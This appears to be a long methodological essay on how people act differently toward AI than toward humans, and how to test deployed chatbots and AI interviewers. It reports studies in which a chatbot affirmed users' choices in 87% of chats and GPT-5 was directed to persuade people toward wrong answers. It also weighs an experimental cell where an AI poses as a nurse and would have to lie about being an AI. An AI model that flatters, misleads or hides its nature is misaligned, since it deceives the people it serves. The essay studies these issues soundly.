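Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play against each other and then against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number so that everyone would share the prize.

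They were wrong about these models. ChatGPT and Claude, in versions that were already old, had both picked 50. The mistake did no harm, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. But a developer who looked only at how the models played would have predicted wrongly how people would play against them.

The order of play is a weakness in the experiment. Every student played against humans first, and people may choose lower numbers simply because they have had longer to think. In one of the four sessions, this version of the game came at the start. Without that session, the gap in averages shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). The rise in zeros is similar to before, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but it is not quite significant either (p = 0.066).

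Other games measure generosity and trust. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) compared how people played five games with a human and with an AI that decided on that human's behalf. In all five, people's choices toward the AI reduced the players' total welfare. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer suggests how to split some money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the split. Proposers offered less when an AI would respond. When participants didn't know whether they faced a person or an AI, they behaved much as they did toward a person, so a score from human games may be more accurate for a system when users can't tell whether it is an AI.

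Conversation can change how people play against a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points, and mutual defection earns each 17. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which gave players a reason to maintain cooperation. Three groups knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and a fourth played against other participants.

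| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Before each game | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

With the same chat schedule, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human. The gap of about 8 points in the AI's favour was of borderline significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. No group played with a human without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated a silent AI worse than a silent person.

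The averages were similar, but people played differently with human and AI partners. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that about 40% of participants with a human partner played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Almost nobody played that way with the AI. The most common strategy there was to always cooperate (40%, against 15% with a human). Testing an agent only on the human games would therefore prepare it for retaliation that many people apparently don't use against an AI.

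These estimates are less certain than they look. Someone who always cooperates and someone who plays tit-for-tat behave identically until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection. The two groups also played in different cities and had different amounts of time to chat. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, so people may have responded to its reliability as well as to its being an AI. When cooperation with it broke down even with chat before every round, the human had defected first 95% of the time.

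The pooled evidence is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these games. The review by Zhou and colleagues found that people were less generous toward machines but showed no clear difference in strategic choices. As with disclosure, opposite effects could cancel out in that average, so anyone evaluating a bargaining system should not assume that people will play harder or softer against it without testing that particular kind of bargaining.

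### When people's choices train the system

People may also change their behaviour to influence what a system learns. In the 2023 experiment by Treiman and colleagues, 213 people played the responder in 24 rounds of the ultimatum game, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the rounds were supposedly with an AI and half with another person. About half the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

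Believing that an AI was learning from them led participants to reject more of the unfair offers ($3 or less), but it did not change how they treated fair offers. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

The sacrifice was tiny. Participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so some may have been fairer because they felt watched. In a second experiment, people rejected unfair offers more often even when only others would encounter the AI, so self-interest is not the whole explanation.

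*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments and found that people who had trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers when they played the game again later, knowing that their choices would no longer train anything. Kool cautions in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis) that participants may not have been thinking about the future, and that the set-up may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

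This complicates the remedy of retraining a system on its own conversations. If a company tells customers that it trains on their chats, they may make choices they otherwise wouldn't, and removing the notice may not restore their old habits right away. Also, not everyone who knows they are training a system will try to teach it fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

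A system's predictions can change people's behaviour even if the system learns nothing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which people could give up a guaranteed reward for a chance at a larger one that depended on what an AI had predicted they would do. In one experiment, the supposed AI made the same prediction in all five rounds. When it predicted that people would keep the guaranteed reward, more and more of them did so, and its apparent accuracy rose.

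## Predicting over-trust: when people act on what an AI tells them

A partner effect can also appear after the AI has answered, when people decide what to do with the answer. A customer who reads a wrong answer about an overdraft fee and ignores it loses nothing, while one who acts on it may lose money. Acting on an answer is reliance, and over-trust means relying on answers that are wrong, or relying on answers more than their accuracy warrants. Someone who checks a transcript can count the wrong answers but usually can't see what the customer did next. The harm depends on both:

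harm rate = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people follow

In an invented example, a bank's staff and its chatbot each answer 10% of customers' questions wrong. Customers follow 40% of the staff's wrong answers and 60% of the chatbot's. The harm rate is then 4% for the staff and 6% for the chatbot, although both would score the same on an accuracy test. To do no more harm than the staff, the chatbot would have to cut its error rate to about 6.7%.

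The harm rate leaves out the benefit of relying on good answers. Suppose customers follow 70% of the correct answers from staff and 90% of those from the chatbot. Then 270 customers ignore a correct answer from staff, and 90 ignore one from the chatbot. The chatbot therefore leads 20 more people than the staff do to act on a wrong answer, and 180 fewer to ignore a right one. Customers are better off with the chatbot unless acting on a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That could easily be true for questions about pension transfers but is unlikely to be true for questions about opening hours.

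### How experiments measure appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI is not enough to measure over-trust, because they may have already held the same view, or may accept everything without checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure more than agreement. It adopts a definition by Schemmer and colleagues, in which reliance is appropriate if people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

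In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. If they changed their answer, that suggests the advice influenced them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start can't be used to measure reliance. If they disagreed and one of them was right, there are four possible outcomes.

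| First answer | AI's advice | Participant switches | Participant stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two scores that researchers compute from these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of people in the first row who switch, and relative self-reliance is the share in the second row who stay. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so only people who can tell good advice from bad score high on both.

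The method makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, but many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and these people may be easier to sway. The participants are also rarely the people who would use the system. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

Asking people how much they trust the AI is cheaper, but their answers predict their behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

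### The same puzzles with an AI or a human adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly compared AI and human advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was right, and participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

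In the last discussion, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so the results fit the scheme above.

| Participant's first answer | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (adviser right) | 78% | 65% |
| Right (adviser wrong) | 63% | 33% |

The AI persuaded people more often than the human advisers in both cases, but its lead was larger when it was wrong. If 10% of an adviser's answers were wrong, the rates in the second row would give harm rates of 6.3% for the AI and 3.3% for the human, counting only people who would otherwise have been right. The AI's overall advantage is well established: people ended up with its answer in 83% of all discussions, compared with 65% for human advisers. Its larger lead on wrong answers could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

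The researchers instructed GPT-5 to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary chatbot might have less influence. The human advisers were strangers recruited online with no special knowledge of the questions, so a trained bank clerk would probably have done better.

Whether people believed their adviser was an AI doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers called every adviser "an advisor", and 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. But about half of those with a human adviser also thought they had talked to an AI, and they changed their minds about as often as the others with a human adviser. What GPT-5 wrote probably mattered more. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

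### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

In Jones and colleagues' earlier experiments with another model, GPT-4.5, the model's record made no difference to how persuasive it was when participants never learned the correct answers. The model argued for the right answer in either all of the first four discussions or none of them. In the fifth discussion, on a question that these participants were unsure about, it persuaded 89% of them if it had always been wrong and 90% if it had always been right.

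Another experiment used questions that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, the model that had already given four wrong answers still persuaded 48% of participants to abandon the correct answer. This fell to 21% when participants received feedback after each discussion.

Bank customers seldom get such feedback. Someone who follows wrong advice about a fee may find out from the next statement, or never. The problem is at least as serious in medicine. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* that people trusted an AI's advice even when it was inaccurate.

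Telling people how accurate the system is can partly replace experience. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. With help from a poor AI adviser, people did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed how accurate the adviser was.

### Evidence of too little reliance

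People also reject a lot of good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. The AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Participants also followed 61% of its wrong advice. They were right at most about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

Visible errors seem to damage trust in an AI more than trust in a person. When Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback, a GPT-5 adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90% of them in the last discussion, while one that had been wrong half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. The share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people follow can therefore change. It may fall quickly among customers who catch an error and stay high among those who don't.

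These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found no average difference in acting on trust between machine and human partners that performed equally well. GPT-5 argued at greater length than the humans did and may also have argued better.

People can also rate an AI adviser highly without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told people who their adviser was, but a third of those with a human adviser didn't believe it.

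Participants found the AI far more trustworthy than the human advisers (an effect size of 0.92). But they donated £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The data are still compatible with AI advice reducing donations by as much as £10.

People might follow an AI on a physics puzzle but not on a donation because the puzzle has a right answer they don't know, whereas they know how much money they want to keep. The AI and human advisers also recommended almost the same donation when they named an amount (£36.70 from the AI, £35.90 from people), so participants had little difference to act on.

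Testing the AI by itself with a list of fixed questions would have given the wrong idea of the advice people received. When Maier and colleagues put the decision directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the user, affirming what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

### What makes people follow an answer

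Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people can judge an answer from its wording. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from a language model, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the model's accuracy.

They were also poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the model's explanations didn't convey.

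In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. Matching these phrases to the probabilities the model assigned to its answers made people's judgements of the answers more accurate.

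However, this did not improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A warning is of limited use to someone who has no better answer, so a bank that adds one should also tell customers who to ask. The models in these experiments are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. With a more accurate chatbot, customers would see fewer errors, but they might also check its answers less.

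Detailed explanations, like long ones, can lead people to follow more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed more of the correct advice with a richer version of the interface (77%, up from 68%), but also more of the wrong advice (65%, up from 56%). Sources seem more useful. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that they help people reject a language model's wrong answers, although they can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

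People can mistake fluent wording for accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Arguing for an answer in conversation is also much more persuasive than just stating it. On questions participants had answered correctly and confidently, Jones and colleagues found that a discussion with GPT-4.5 changed 42% of people's minds, while a one-line message naming the wrong answer changed 17%.

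Higher stakes can reduce over-reliance because they make checking worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis contrast a low-stakes task, judging the mood of a tweet, with a higher-stakes one, avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss. But people rely more on an AI when a task is complex and they lack the expertise to judge it. A customer deciding about a mortgage has more reason to check than a paid participant solving puzzles, but may be less able to. An evaluator can't assume that real stakes will make customers more careful than the people in these experiments.

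### Why records of human advice can mislead

People seem to judge machines the way they have learned to judge human advisers. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might reasonably expect that friend to write good sentences too. People form beliefs about language models in a similar way, but a model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. A chatbot that explains compound interest perfectly may still be wrong about the bank's own fees.

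Signs of doubt also differ between people and language models. A long, careful answer takes a person time to write, and someone who doesn't know much will often keep it short. A language model can write several confident paragraphs whether or not the answer is right.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, human advisers who had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves persuaded only 26% of people in the last discussion. Those who had to argue for a right answer they had rejected persuaded 74%. The first group may have argued badly for something they knew to be false, or their partners may have sensed that they didn't mean it. GPT-5 persuaded 63% when it argued for a wrong answer. Records of human advice may therefore show people ignoring bad advice partly because the adviser's doubts were visible. An evaluator who takes the follow rate from such records would be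 assuming that a chatbot shows similar doubts when it gives bad advice, which it may not.

### Who asks the AI in the first place

Over-trust also depends on who brings which problems to the AI. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang on how people choose between human and AI advisers. In the first, 965 people imagined having heavy credit card debt, caused by medical bills or frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the debt to a human adviser if it came from medical bills, but not if it came from frivolous spending. In the second, with 744 people, describing the AI as more competent also made people favour it more.

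In the third experiment, people described an embarrassing money or computer problem of their own and earned more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI. If a bank tests its chatbot on old conversations with staff, the test may therefore contain fewer embarrassing problems and more excuses than customers will bring to the chatbot. The bank also can't assume that customers with embarrassing problems will check the answer with someone else, since they may have chosen the chatbot to avoid other people. None of the three experiments measured whether people followed the advice they got.

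Free choice affects how people judge the AI afterwards. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Across three studies with 1,951 participants, 63% to 76% chose the AI. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to an AI or a human, told them which they had, and let them chat for five minutes.

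Among people who had chosen to talk to the AI, those who got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI didn't rate the conversation higher on either measure. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whichever partner people had chosen, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies.

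A pilot that only volunteers join can therefore make an AI look better than it will to patients who have no choice. But preferences change with use. After the chat, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and found that their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Patients who would have asked for a nurse in the first week may ask for the AI a month later, and may also rely on it more or less than they did at first.

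## Measuring how far behaviour has changed

The experiments so far suggest how the clinic's patients might behave differently when an AI interviews them, but not how large the difference would be. To measure it, the clinic has to run its own experiment, and it must first decide what to compare.

### The label, the interviewer or both

The clinic could vary only the label, by having nurses conduct every interview and telling half the patients that an AI is asking. It could vary only the interviewer, by giving every patient the same description. Or it could cross the two in a two-by-two design, which has four groups, usually called cells. Suppose these shares of heavy drinkers mentioned their drinking:

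| | Patients hear "nurse" | Patients hear "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse conducts the interview | 70% | 60% |
| AI conducts the interview | 64% | 50% |

The clinic's old records correspond to the top left cell, and its plan to the bottom right. A main effect is the average effect of changing one thing, and the interaction is how much that effect depends on the other thing:

label effect = ½ [(60 − 70) + (50 − 64)] = −12 points

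interviewer effect = ½ [(64 − 70) + (50 − 60)] = −8 points

interaction = (50 − 64) − (60 − 70) = −4 points

The two main effects always add up to the difference between the old records and the planned use, which is 20 points here. So the design shows how much of the loss comes from what patients believe and how much from what the AI does. In this example, most of the loss comes from the label, though better questions could recover some of the rest. The interaction means that the loss from the label is four points larger when an AI really is asking.

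Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used this design for replies to medical questions on an online forum. Participants read one question and one reply, which either a physician or ChatGPT had written, and the researchers randomly varied which of the two they named as the author. These are the average ratings for empathy, from 1 to 5:

| | Named author: physician | Named author: chatbot |
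|---|---|---|
| Physician wrote the reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| ChatGPT wrote the reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |

ChatGPT's replies scored 1.02 points higher on average, and the chatbot label lowered ratings by 0.30, with no sign that the two effects interacted. A hospital that compared only the two correctly labelled conditions would see a gain of 0.72 and might never notice that the label had lowered the ratings.

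The label effect is less certain than it looks, because the researchers kept only 1,454 of the 2,484 people they recruited. Participants had to pass an attention check, remember the named author and summarise the question accurately. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started equal in size, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

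The design needs several changes before it can measure what people say. Ruben's participants imagined being the patient and rated a finished reply, so they had nothing of their own to reveal or hide. The clinic's patients would have to talk about their own health, be told the label before they start, and get live replies. The outcome would be what they say in the transcript, since a patient can find an interviewer warm and still not mention their drinking.

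If patients write first, their opening messages provide another check. The real interviewer hasn't replied yet, so can't have influenced these messages. The table's two rows should therefore match, apart from chance, though its columns may differ. If the rows differ by more than chance would explain, the random assignment may have failed, or something on the screen may have revealed the real interviewer.

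### The cell that requires a lie

The bottom left cell is the hardest to justify, because the clinic would be telling patients that an AI is a nurse. Doing so may also be illegal in the EU, where the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to design certain systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI (CADE Project, *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*).

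The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market. But the second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's obligations could reach many more research projects than the AI community realises. A clinic that wants to try a commercial interviewer on its own patients may therefore not be exempt.

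Having an AI pose as a nurse also creates a practical problem, because patients may ask whether they are talking to an AI. The AI must then either lie to the patient or ruin the experiment by telling the truth. *RealityTest* (2026) describes several ways people try to find out. Some ask outright, some ask about their conversation partner's life or feelings, and some make a request such as "Can you send me a photo?"

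The top right cell, where a nurse poses as an AI, also involves deception. A patient who confides something shameful because they believe no person is listening has told a person, and explaining this afterwards doesn't undo it. The clinic would need an ethics committee's approval and should let patients withdraw their interviews. Ruben and colleagues could use false labels with little risk because their participants were only rating strangers' posts. Even so, they call it an "ethical imperative" to tell patients when a chatbot has helped to write a reply.

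Without the bottom left cell, the clinic can still measure the drop from 70% to 60% when the label changes and from 60% to 50% when the interviewer changes, but it can't measure the interaction between the two. If it only wants to know whether to trust its old score, it can compare the two honest cells without deceiving anyone. I think most evaluators should start with that comparison.

Whichever cells it uses, the clinic should ask patients afterwards who they think interviewed them. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked by text in three-person teams. They identified about 32% of their AI teammates as AI, but also mistook about 28% of their human teammates for AI. The clinic should report patients' beliefs next to the main result, but its analysis should still include patients who guessed wrong.

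### When patients can choose

Random assignment shows how similar patients behave with each interviewer, but not how patients behave when they choose the interviewer themselves, as many clinics will allow. To measure that, a trial can add a choice arm, an extra group whose members choose their interviewer. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) describes a version that Rücker proposed in 1989, which first randomly decides who gets to choose and then randomly assigns everyone else.

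Suppose 60% of heavy drinkers in the choice arm pick the AI, and 62% of those who do mention their drinking. Of the 40% who pick the nurse, 61% mention it. Anyone who looked only at these patients would conclude that the interviewer makes no difference.

The randomly assigned groups show otherwise. Patients assigned to the AI are a mixture of people who would have picked it and people who wouldn't, and 50% of them mention their drinking. If r is the rate among those who would have picked the nurse, then

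0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × r = 50%

which gives r = 32%. The same calculation for the nurse's group completes the table.

| Heavy drinkers who | Mention it to the nurse | Mention it to the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| would pick the AI (60%) | 76% | 62% | −14 |
| would pick the nurse (40%) | 61% | 32% | −29 |
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | −20 |

Both kinds of patient say less to the AI. The choice arm didn't show this because the patients who picked the AI were more open to begin with. The clinic can still use that arm to predict that, if patients could choose, 61.6% would mention their drinking and the tool would catch 59.3% of heavy drinkers, just under the required 60%.

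The calculation assumes that being allowed to choose doesn't itself affect what people say. But patients might disclose more to an interviewer they picked. They may also choose differently once the choice has consequences. Chicago Booth describes how job applicants could choose strategically if they know the employer draws conclusions from their choice.

How people get the choice matters too. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, 69% of applicants who came in person picked the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Applicants who picked the AI also had lower test scores than those assigned to it, but this comparison is bound to understate the difference between people who would pick the AI and people who wouldn't. If about four in five people would pick the AI, then most of the assigned group would have picked it too.

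Alternatively, the clinic can ask every patient for a preference before assigning them at random, as Shi and colleagues did in their study of emotional support. It can then compare patients with the same preference directly. Some who prefer the nurse will refuse the AI, and *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) shows how to account for them. They see the nurse whichever group they are in, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups. If the groups differ by 20 points and 80% of patients accept the AI, the effect on those who accept it is 20 / 0.8 = 25 points.

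The clinic should also assign patients before any of them can drop out. In one experiment in *Better Together*, the researchers invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and 1,108 of them, about a quarter, completed it. The researchers randomly assigned candidates only after this, which suited a test of how recruiters used the interview reports. A clinic that did the same would learn only about patients who were willing to talk to an AI.

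### What to count

The best measure is still what patients say about their drinking, checked against a blood test. Other measures can show whether the rest of the interview has changed.

The length of patients' turns is very easy to measure, but clickable answers and merged messages can distort it, as they did in Hewitt and Beaver's customer-service records. The clinic should therefore give both interviewers the same interface and count words per question. Length works best as a warning sign that something has changed.

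A problem with surveys is that few people answer them. Jabarian and Henkel's partner company invited 19,200 applicants to a survey about their experience, and only 14% completed it. The researchers randomly varied whether the invitation came before or after the hiring decision, to test whether applicants were answering strategically in the hope of getting the job, and found no evidence that they were.

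A rubric, which is a list of qualities each with a scale and a description, can capture things that a word count misses. Zhang and Yu had a language model score customers' messages from 1 to 5 on grammar, politeness, vocabulary, informativeness, clarity and emotion, and found differences in style but not in informativeness. A language model can score thousands of messages, but its scores for other qualities may depend on style. One of Zhang and Yu's examples is a polite request for help with a trip to Paris, which they had a model shorten to "paris next month. flights hotels?" Both versions ask for the same thing. If a model used as a judge gives the short one a lower score for informativeness, style is affecting the score, and the clinic could wrongly conclude that people tell an AI less. The clinic can test its judge on a few hundred pairs like this one before relying on the scores.

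The clinic should also compare the judge's labels with people's. For RealityTest, two researchers labelled 300 messages to refine the instructions for their language model, and then 100 new ones to test it. The model's agreement with them was 0.83, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also reported the agreement for speech and text separately, and the clinic should do the same for the nurse's and the AI's interviews. Suppose 70% of heavy drinkers mention their drinking to each interviewer, but they are terser with the AI, so the judge detects 95% of the mentions to the nurse and only 80% of those to the AI. The clinic would then measure 66.5% and 56%, a gap of 10.5 points, even though patients mentioned their drinking equally often to both.

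Ruben and colleagues had five or six trained assistants rate the wording of each medical reply. The assistants didn't know who had written the replies, and their training never mentioned AI or chatbots. With interviews, hiding the interviewer's lines isn't enough to keep raters blind, because a patient's own remarks can reveal whether the interviewer was a person or an AI.

### Training a classifier to spot the difference

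All of these measures require someone to decide in advance what might change. A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, can detect differences nobody thought of. The clinic would train one to predict whether a patient wrote a message to a nurse or to an AI, and then test it on messages left out of its training.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) uses this method for a related question: whether a classifier can tell AI-written social media replies from human ones. The researchers gave the classifier equal numbers of both, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an accuracy close to 50% on new replies means the classifier can't tell them apart. The researchers repeated the training three times and averaged the results.

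The accuracy can be read as a distance. For each type of message x, the best guess is whichever partner receives that type more often. With equal numbers of messages to each partner, the best possible accuracy is

½ Σ max[pA(x), pH(x)] = ½ (1 + D), where D = ½ Σ |pA(x) − pH(x)|

D is called the total variation distance. It is 0 if people send both partners the same mix of messages and 1 if the two mixes have nothing in common. Rearranging the formula gives D = 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a distance of 0.5.

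In the clinic, 70% of heavy drinkers mention their drinking to the nurse and 50% to the AI. A classifier using only this difference would label conversations that mention drinking "nurse" and the rest "AI". It would be right 60% of the time, which gives a distance, D, of 0.2. The input shift can't exceed D times the gap between the tool's best and worst success rates. Here that limit is 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, equal to the loss in the clinic example. But a real classifier may miss patterns, so its accuracy gives only a minimum for D. An accuracy of 50% is therefore weak evidence that behaviour hasn't changed if the classifier is poor or was trained on little data. It also gives no information about conditional shift.

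High accuracy can also mislead, because the classifier may be detecting only a change in style. Suppose customers write "please" in 60% of their messages to staff and 10% of their messages to a chatbot. A classifier that looks only for "please" will be right 75% of the time, but a tool that ignores the word will do as well as before. To find out whether more than style has changed, an evaluator can train a second classifier on content alone, such as a list of the symptoms each patient mentioned. If its accuracy is only about 50%, the first classifier was probably relying on style.

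The classifier will also use any other difference between the two sets of messages. If staff handle complaints while the chatbot resets passwords, it can succeed by recognising the topic. Zhang and Yu compared existing messages from customers who hadn't been randomly assigned to staff or chatbot, so a difference in the customers' problems could have contributed to the differences they found. The clinic avoids this problem by assigning patients at random. It should still delete button labels and greetings by name, and keep all of a patient's messages in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising individuals. The clinic can get a useful baseline by running the same test on nurse interviews from two different months. If the classifier can tell March from April 58% of the time, then telling nurse interviews from AI interviews 60% of the time is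 weak evidence that patients behave differently toward the AI.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose the clinic runs the honest comparison and ends up with 200 heavy drinkers in each group, of whom 70% mention their drinking to the nurse and 50% to the AI. The difference is 20 points. Its standard error, which indicates how far such a difference typically strays by chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.048

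or about 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, and even the low end is more than the 7.5 points the clinic can afford to lose.

If one patient in five is a heavy drinker, as in the earlier example, this takes 2,000 interviews and 2,000 blood tests. Detecting a smaller change takes more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 7.5 points, the clinic would need about 620 heavy drinkers in each group, or about 6,200 patients in total.

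The two-by-two design needs a much larger sample to estimate the interaction than to estimate the main effects. With 200 heavy drinkers in each of the four cells, the standard error is about 3.4 points for the main effects and 6.8 for the interaction. An interaction of 4 points would be smaller than its standard error, and it would take about 2,300 heavy drinkers per cell to make it twice as large as its standard error. A clinic can therefore expect to learn about the main effects but little about the interaction.

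These figures assume that the patients' answers are independent of each other. If a single nurse conducts all the interviews, the clinic is comparing the AI with that nurse, who may be unusually good or bad at getting people to talk. Several nurses should take part, and the analysis should allow for differences between them.

### What the experiment can and can't attribute to the conversation

Finding out what in the interviews made the difference is harder. Fresh and Shin warn that random assignment answers fewer questions of this kind than researchers tend to think. They distinguish several estimands, the exact quantities a study sets out to estimate. Their framework covers how a conversation affects people afterwards and leaves what people say during it for later work, but most of it also applies in the clinic.

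| Estimand | The clinic's question | Does random assignment answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Do patients mention drinking less often if the clinic sends them to the AI? | Yes |
| Opening message | Does the line "you will now chat with an AI" reduce mentions? | Yes, if only that line varies |
| Policy | Does one set of instructions for the AI work better than another? | Yes, if the system stays the same throughout |
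| Later message | Does a follow-up question about poor sleep help? | Only if the software chooses it at random at that point |
| Feature | Do longer or warmer interviews bring out more? | Not without further assumptions |
| Whole conversation | Would a patient have said more in a different interview? | Not without further assumptions |

This is difficult because patients help to create the conversation. Talkative patients make interviews longer and may also be more willing to mention their drinking. Longer interviews would then contain more mentions of drinking even if length had no effect, and a clinic that told its AI to keep patients talking would gain nothing. Features also often occur together. For example, warm questions are often longer.

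Fresh and Shin suggest moving the random choice into the conversation. Whenever a patient mentions poor sleep, for example, the software could pick at random between asking about alcohol and asking about stress. The clinic would learn which question works better at that point, though only for patients who bring up their sleep.

A policy here is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next message. If an AI remembers earlier patients, or the vendor updates it halfway through the study, it doesn't follow a single policy, and the result doesn't describe any particular system. Nurses also change as they learn and get tired, and the transcript doesn't record their tone of voice or facial expressions.

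The same framework can help with patients who don't believe the label. Suppose 85% of patients who hear "AI" believe it, while 25% of those who hear "nurse" think they are talking to an AI. The label has then changed the belief of 60% of patients. If the label effect is 12 points, the effect among those patients is 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. This calculation works only if the label never pushes anyone towards the opposite belief and affects what people say only through what they believe. The second condition is doubtful, because people wrote more to the chatbot called Sam even though most suspected it was a chatbot.

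### Measuring again after launch

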